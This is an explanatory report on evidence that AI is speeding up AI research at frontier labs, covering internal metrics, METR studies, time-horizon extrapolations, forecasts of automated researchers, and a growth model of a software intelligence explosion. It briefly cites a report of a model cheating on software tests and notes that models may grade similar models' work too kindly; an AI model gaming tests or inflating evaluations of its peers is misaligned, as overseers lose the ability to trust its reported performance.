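In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure all of its research work at once with an R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates work on a scale designed by Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

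Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work the company measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic made these ratings by having its own models review Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method among the difficulties the company acknowledges. A model might judge work by a similar model too kindly. Records are also uneven, because an agent logs each step it takes, while a person may settle a question in conversation and write nothing down. These problems make the 26% level doubtful, but they could explain the whole rise from under 1% only if they had grown a great deal in six months.

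Even taken at face value, the index measures the share of work in which Claude has a certain role, and converting that share into a research speed requires further assumptions. If the 26% used to fill 26% of researchers' time and now fills none, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The work on which Claude collaborates would raise that figure by an unknown amount. Time spent supervising Claude would lower it, as would any tasks that people delegate only because delegating takes little effort.

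### OpenAI's research intern

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Like the time horizon, this is a claim about capability, and OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research will probably not rise as fast as its measures of agent use.

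Those measures have risen. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at OpenAI's customer prices. These figures measure what goes into research, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding a serious bug.

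Two of OpenAI's observations are closer to measuring research results. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had more computing power, so the increase can't all be credited to the agents. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help have declined, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments. These changes save a small amount of human time, which the count of agent-hours doesn't measure.

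OpenAI also tried to measure whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged the outcome. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. The time saved depends on how much help the agent needs. Answering one question in an afternoon takes a researcher almost no time, but a researcher who has to check on the agent every half hour has not really delegated the task.

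Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results more pessimistically, as showing that the 80% horizon on real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes while the horizons METR measured rose sharply. OpenAI says that success rates generally rose across several task lengths during the same period, January to July 2026.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose agents' success rate stays at 80% on 15-minute tasks but rises from 40% to 55% on six-hour tasks. The 80% horizon has not moved, but the agents have become considerably more useful for long tasks. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI says they increasingly delegate longer, higher-level work. If they give better agents vaguer assignments, success rates will hold steady even as ability improves.

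Anthropic's records suggest instead that agents are still becoming more useful. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of Claude's coding sessions succeeded without correction in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude model judged these sessions too, and Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by how long a person would need. Even so, Naam's reading is only weak evidence that agents have stopped becoming more useful.

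### Trials and field studies outside the laboratories

A randomised trial can estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, which a company's records cannot show. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but AI had increased their time by 19%.

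The slowdown is a dated result, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also knew their projects so well that a tool had less to add. Their misjudgement of the tools' effect may last longer. In terms of speed, they believed they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, when the actual figure was 0.84. They overestimated their speed by about half, on work they had just finished.

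*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included a slight slowdown. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR thought the true gain was likely larger than its estimate. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve, which is unfortunate because they are the only studies here that randomly assign the same kind of work to be done with or without AI.

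Speed is also worth less if someone has to redo the work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after adjusting for the fact that maintainers also reject some human-written fixes. The result shows that code can pass the tests and still need a good deal of human work. It does not prove that the agents could never have satisfied the maintainers, because they dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would.

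Field studies also track what reaches users. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

That pattern is close to what Amdahl's law predicts. If coding is 40% of the work of producing a release and becomes 2.8 times faster, releases should come 1.35 times as fast. The match is partly luck, since activity is not the same as coding speed and the 40% is invented. The downloads are harder to explain. Some of the additional releases may have been of little interest to anyone, and a laboratory can similarly waste effort on experiments that nobody needed.

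### Twelve times the output, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff have reported increasingly large productivity gains from AI. In March 2026 the company polled 130 members of its research teams about the projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much on those projects as they would have without AI models. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express reports that by the autumn, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

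The 2025 trial is one reason to be suspicious of such answers, and METR (2026) gives others. In reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected to the company's use of an earlier staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated their speed by the same proportion as the developers in the trial, the March median of 4 would fall to about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, but a correction of that size would be unsurprising.

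METR could then compare what staff said with how fast the models were improving. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the source of the 1.9-fold estimate from Anthropic's capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that benchmark progress over the past year equalled that of the two years before it.

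The figures below are hard to compare until one knows what each researcher or company counted and what they compared it with.

| Figure | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 12× (Anthropic staff, autumn 2026) | own estimate of productivity | working without AI |
| 8× (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | lines of code merged per engineer | 2024 |
| 4× (Anthropic staff, March 2026) | own estimate of output | working without AI models |
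| up to 2.8× (Demirer and colleagues) | coding activity | before or without AI tools |
| 1.9× (METR, October 2026) | yearly gain on a capability index | Anthropic before October 2025 |
| 1.3× (Demirer and colleagues) | software releases | before or without AI tools |
| 0.84× (METR trial, early 2025) | speed at finishing assigned tasks | tasks done without AI |

Apart from the old trial, the figures tend to be smaller when they measure something closer to a finished result. Partial automation alone could account for much of the gap between 12 and 1.9. If a bit more than half of the work that goes into a better model became 12 times faster and the rest did not speed up, progress would be 1.9 times faster. The slow part could be human work, or it could be the weeks that a training run takes.

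Different baselines also explain some of the gap. Employees compared their work with having no AI. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with an earlier period when its engineers were already using Claude to write code, so the baseline includes any help they got then. METR's comparison could therefore understate the uplift over a laboratory with no AI tools. Timing probably matters too, because researchers do much of the work behind a model months before it is finished, with older and weaker tools.

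METR's estimate is the best available evidence on whether research at one company has become faster, because it is based on the models the research produced rather than on what the researchers were doing. However, it covers only what benchmarks measure, which METR describes as "well specified tasks".

METR concluded that AI accounts for a majority of the increase, and that its share has grown over time. The increase is 0.9 of the old pace, so a majority could be anything from just over 0.45 to the full 0.9. METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the acceleration by scaling up its training runs faster than before. Other possible causes include more staff, more computing power for experiments, and catching up with competitors, which Naam emphasises. If any of these contributed, AI's share would be smaller.

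Sceptics could also object that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone show a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the same slope as before. A single jump would not keep adding to capability as a steeper slope would. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this objection in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He replies that the company's newer internal models have continued to improve at the faster rate, and that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is a good reply if the scores are sound, but nobody outside the company can test those models.

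METR could report its conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers did not all agree about it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. He came close to METR's main conclusion when he wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

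His reason for secrecy is fair, and it would apply to any laboratory that had found a way to speed itself up. But the parts Anthropic removed include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is what a forecaster most needs. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Outsiders can therefore know that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but they can't check why METR expects nothing obvious to slow it down.

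## Extrapolating the trends to dates

The third claim in the chain is that current trends will last long enough to indicate when AI systems will be able to do whole research projects. Forecasters can extend a measured trend, build a model that combines several trends, or ask well-informed people for their judgement. In 2026, forecasters using these methods gave dates from 2027 to 2050. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because they are forecasting different events.

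### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest forecast needs only a current time horizon, a target and a doubling time:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Consider​ing one target, a research project that would take a skilled person three months, gives a rough date. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so the project is about 500 hours long. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The project is 42 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 5.4 times (log₂ 42) to reach it. If each doubling takes 89 days, that would take about 480 days, until May 2027.

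At that point AI systems would still fail on half of such projects. A laboratory that wants 80% success has to extrapolate from a shorter horizon, which Naam puts at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Starting from a slightly more cautious 3.1 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double 7.3 times to reach the length of these projects.

| Doubling time | 50% success, from 12 hours in February 2026 | 80% success, from 3.1 hours in March 2026 |
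|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | November 2027 | August 2028 |
| 131 days | January 2028 | October 2028 |
| 196 days | December 2028 | February 2030 |
| 207 days | February 2029 | May 2030 |

Requiring an 80% success rate delays the date by seven to fifteen months. Chan and colleagues use the fastest of these trends, a doubling about every three months, and tentatively suggest that AI systems will complete projects of several months by mid-2028. At that rate, the 50% horizon would pass 500 hours a year earlier, so their date allows for a higher required success rate or some slowing of the trend.

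### Why the doubling times differ

To find a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. METR gets 196 days from models released since 2019, 131 days from those since 2023 and 89 days from those since 2024.

The last two differ partly because of GPT-4. The original version, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the version OpenAI released that November had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A line that starts in 2023 includes those eight flat months, which a line that starts in 2024 leaves out.

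One reason to use the shorter window is that the trend may have changed in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, but that window leaves few models to fit. Even for the window since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older task suite, the two recent windows gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the fitted trend steeper.

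Of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human completion times. A January note on the measure's limitations, written by one of its main authors (METR, 2026), relays Tom Cunningham's warning that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In April, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The result for Mythos Preview fits the faster trend but can't settle whether the acceleration is real, because only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*).

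Still, a doubling time of 196 days looks too slow for predicting the next two years. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to about 3.6 hours a year later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its wide interval was 5.3 hours. Four months per doubling is a more reasonable central value if progress does not slow.

### Uncertain starting points and unclear targets

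Halving the starting horizon delays the forecast by one doubling time, however distant the target. In a March review of its own modelling, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by up to 35%. At four months per doubling, that would delay the forecast date for the three-month project by at most two and a half months. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the horizon to about seven hours, which delays the date by three months.

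Uncertainty in the time-horizon estimates matters more. The full interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of growth at the trend rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest of METR's three estimates would put the same project in April 2028, and the highest would put it in October 2026.

It is also unclear what a horizon of several months would mean. Most human projects of that length involve working with other people, but every task in METR's suite is self-contained. METR asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone, but this can't be determined from its tasks, none of which involve a back-and-forth with a human.

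Naam disputes both the starting point and the growth rate. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes inside Google and, after adjusting for vague assignments and faulty tools, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Growing from 16 minutes to 500 hours takes 10.9 doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months from October 2026, it would reach 500 hours in mid-2030. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing far more slowly than METR's. If it doubled once a year, it would reach 500 hours in 2037.

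The growth rate on real work therefore matters more than the current gap. That rate is hard to measure because assignments are becoming vaguer, but Naam's figures are still a good reason to apply the table's dates only to well-defined, checkable projects.

### Trends that bend

Every date so far assumes exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the last. When METR compared possible curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date.

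There is a good argument that growth in AI systems' time horizons must eventually become faster than exponential. A system that could do anything a person can do would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no limit on the length of the tasks it could complete, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. The argument doesn't establish when the faster growth would start.

A slight bend in the trend greatly changes the dates of distant targets. Suppose doublings start at four months and each is 10% shorter than the last. The date for the three-month project then moves from November 2027 to July 2027. The date for a ten-year project, or 20,000 hours, moves from August 2029 to May 2028, and the horizon becomes infinite by June 2029. If each doubling is instead 10% longer than the last, the dates are April 2028 and the end of 2031. The dates in these two cases differ by nine months for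 the shorter project and by more than three and a half years for the longer one.

Growth could also flatten towards a ceiling, as in an S-curve. If the ceiling were below 500 hours, the horizon would never reach three-month projects. METR has seen no sign of slowing in the horizon data, and points out that forecasters can't reliably estimate a ceiling from the early part of an S-curve, because tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates. A forecaster who expects flattening has to argue from the supply of chips, money or researchers instead.

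### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, combines trends in a model whose main coding milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this milestone and still depend on people to choose its research problems.

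The model forecasts the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a system with improvements in algorithms. Forecasters then decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Originally, each forecaster did this using METR's time horizon, choosing the horizon an Automated Coder would need and estimating how quickly the trend would reach it.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will bend upward. METR's January note shows that changing a single parameter, which controls how difficult each further doubling is, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

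In August 2026 they added two other anchors. Their preferred anchor is the uplift AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how fast the amount above 1 doubles and extend that trend to the uplift they expect from an Automated Coder. For example, if uplift were 1.5 today and the excess doubled every six months, uplift would be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. This anchor is closer to the event they are forecasting than a benchmark is, but it needs a good estimate of current uplift, and engineers judge their own uplift poorly.

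The other new anchor is revenue. Using it assumes that customers' spending on AI tracks how much of the work AI can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Revenue is harder to misjudge than uplift, but it also depends on prices, marketing and competition, and a company can earn a lot from tools that never replace an engineer.

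The forecasts have moved earlier by more than a year. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after then. By April his median was mid-2028. Kokotajlo (2026) reports that Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had switched to METR's new task suite and shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo's from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

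Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours, or one working year, would take 10.7 more doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that would happen in about September 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier, so it must depend partly on growth speeding up or on other evidence.

In November the group revised its forecasts much more sharply, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the company's acceleration came from using AI. Applied to METR's 1.9-fold estimate, that share gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.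 In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their "superhuman AI researcher" is a little easier to reach than the phrase suggests. AI meets the standard roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the best human researchers and no AI. At that point, which resembles what Cotra calls parity, people might still add something useful to the AI team.

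The revision relies heavily on one company's recent record. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase across that range, the AI-driven speed-up would be between about 1.2 and 2.6 times. METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. It had little confidence in its finding that there was no significant bottleneck, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

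Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks their forecast is too aggressive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of their milestone in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Unless there is a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His view seems to fit the evidence better. METR's assessment should lead anyone to expect the milestone sooner, but the range around its factor of 1.9 is too wide to distinguish 2027 from 2028.

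### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made numerical predictions about AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, scored each of these by how fast actual progress was compared with the prediction. A score of 1 means that progress matched the predicted pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Progress on the numerical measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. With more data in July 2026, their preliminary figure rose to about 75%.

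The scenario went from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. If events since publication moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75% of that pace, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would delay these dates. AI's contribution to research could bring them forward.

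Their overall score depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in the original grading, though they consider that a worse indicator. They also graded their own predictions, and the strongest outside criticism concerns what they measured. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks AI could do. AI development can therefore be close to the scenario's schedule on benchmarks and revenue, or even ahead of it on acceleration, while far behind on real research tasks.

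### Panels, platforms and interviews

Judgement-based forecasts draw on evidence that nobody has put into a formula, and they tend to give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would have to put the date of even odds after 2050.

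In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI. The weaker system has to hold a convincing conversation, do well on language and maths tests, and learn an old video game. The stronger one has to pass a harder conversation test and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the second date even if AI had already taken over most research.

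*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the researchers were asked instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so most of that 69-year gap must come from the wording. The survey also predates nearly all the progress described so far.

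| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | a company prefers an all-AI research team to the best all-human one | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | a company would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | same as Kokotajlo | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "general" AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
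| AI Impacts, 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |

The earliest dates are for AI that takes over one kind of work at companies trying hard to automate it, and the latest are for AI that can do nearly everything. Someone could expect an automated coder in 2028 and the Forecasting Research Institute's event decades later without contradiction, if they thought skill at coding would carry over slowly to law, teaching and management.

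The gap between Mowshowitz's forecast and the median expert's comes partly from different expectations about AI progress, not only from different definitions. Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that a system able either to fully automate AI research or to do all digital work will exist in 2027. Doing all digital work is at least as hard as the Forecasting Research Institute's event.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked about systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. This is a much lower bar than replacing researchers, and coding agents have arguably passed it since. The paper doesn't give a median date. Seventeen participants described a similar path, from better coding to increasingly autonomous research. But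 researchers at the leading companies mostly thought this path was clear, while academics more often expected it to require conceptual breakthroughs.

To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had watched confident objections fail one after another, while academics pointed to decades of broken promises. Sceptics also noted that companies need to impress investors. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, so agreement among their researchers is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the study is better for understanding why people disagree than for estimating how common each view is.

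### Forecasters' track records

Recent forecasts of benchmark results have underestimated the pace of progress. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR projected in March 2025 that the time horizon would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Even at the slow doubling time of 196 days, horizons would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month by February 2028. In the nine months after the projection, horizons grew about sixfold, while a seven-month doubling time would have meant growth of 2.4 times. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

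Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz. He argues that they should have paid more attention to what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced on time that it had one, though it wrote the definition of an intern and judged for itself whether it had met it. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports.

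Predictions that AI would take over whole jobs have come too early much more often than predictions about benchmarks. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. One possible explanation for the difference is that benchmarks capture the parts of a job that are easiest to automate. Benchmark forecasts would then tend to be too cautious, and forecasts that assume the rest of the job will follow would tend to be too bold. If so, the time horizon may well reach 500 hours by the end of 2028, but a laboratory might still need its researchers then.

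The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions within two years. Its April 2025 scenario placed full automation of coding at the start of 2027. Less than a year later, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone was late 2029, and by November 2026 he and his colleagues expected the harder research milestone in 2027. They changed their forecasts openly and gave reasons, as good forecasters should. But anyone who based a preparation deadline on these forecasts would have postponed it by more than two years and then brought it forward again, and some preparations take longer than that.

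## Whether automated research makes AI progress accelerate

These forecasts depend heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development. The fourth claim in the chain is that once research is fully automated, improvements in AI would speed it up by more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down. Economists have a simple model of these two effects, and most of the disagreement is about what values to give its parameters and how much the model leaves out.

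### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI research in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how little computing power it needs to reach a given capability, and dA/dt is how fast that quality improves. E is the effective amount of research labour, which counts a faster or more capable researcher as more than one.

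The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is 0, the same number of researchers can improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, their yearly percentage gain halves each time software quality doubles.

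Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ

With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth slows as software improves. For growth to stay steady, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour produces λ/β doublings of software quality. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

Full automation ties research labour to software quality. If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the formula gives

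growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

When λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, even without more researchers or chips. When r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. When r is below 1, AI systems still improve their successors, but progress gradually slows.

The assumption that E rises with A is easy to defend when better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, but harder when it makes each of them more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth. For this reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the result a "labour explosion". Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

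### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues give an example in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double training efficiency.

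| Doublings completed | Length of the latest one | Time since full automation | Pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3× |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3× |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14 months | 3.9× |
| 7 | 26 days | 16 months | 6.6× |
| 9 | 15 days | 17 months | 11× |

Reaching ten times today's pace takes about eight and a half doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. The acceleration is easy to miss at first because progress after ten months is only about twice as fast as today, and most of the speed-up comes in the last few months.

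If the table continued, the doublings would become so short that an infinite number of them would fit into less than 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Exponential models of population growth also fail eventually, but they work well until food or space runs short. A model of accelerating research could be useful in the same way.

The tenfold figure covers only progress in software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. On that assumption, if computing power stopped growing and software progressed ten times as fast as it does today, AI overall would improve five times as fast.

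A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model normally assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would reach the tenfold pace in about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ and β also affect how soon.

### Estimates of r

The values in the example are averages of estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, but the other two intervals,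 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research and staff one-third. Dividing the logarithmic growth of software efficiency by the weighted growth of the inputs gives

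r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

That is just on the other side of the threshold. Both methods assume that software efficiency has grown at a constant rate, because nobody has a good year-by-year record of it.

All of these estimates could be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some software improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains in small ones. Crediting the whole gain to software therefore overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

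The estimates may also be too low. They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better tools. The estimate based on OpenAI's records also leaves out academic research, which the company draws on. Research labour has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including academic research would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. And if one exceptional researcher can find what any number of mediocre ones would miss, more capable AI will add more to research than the model assumes.

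The estimates also extend the model far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested it. The model was built for economies where research labour grows by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply that labour by a hundred or more within a few years.

### How strong the loop is now

These values of r apply to research that AI has fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people and AI systems work together. They draw AI research as a network of arrows, each showing how one quantity affects another. The strength of an arrow is an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%.

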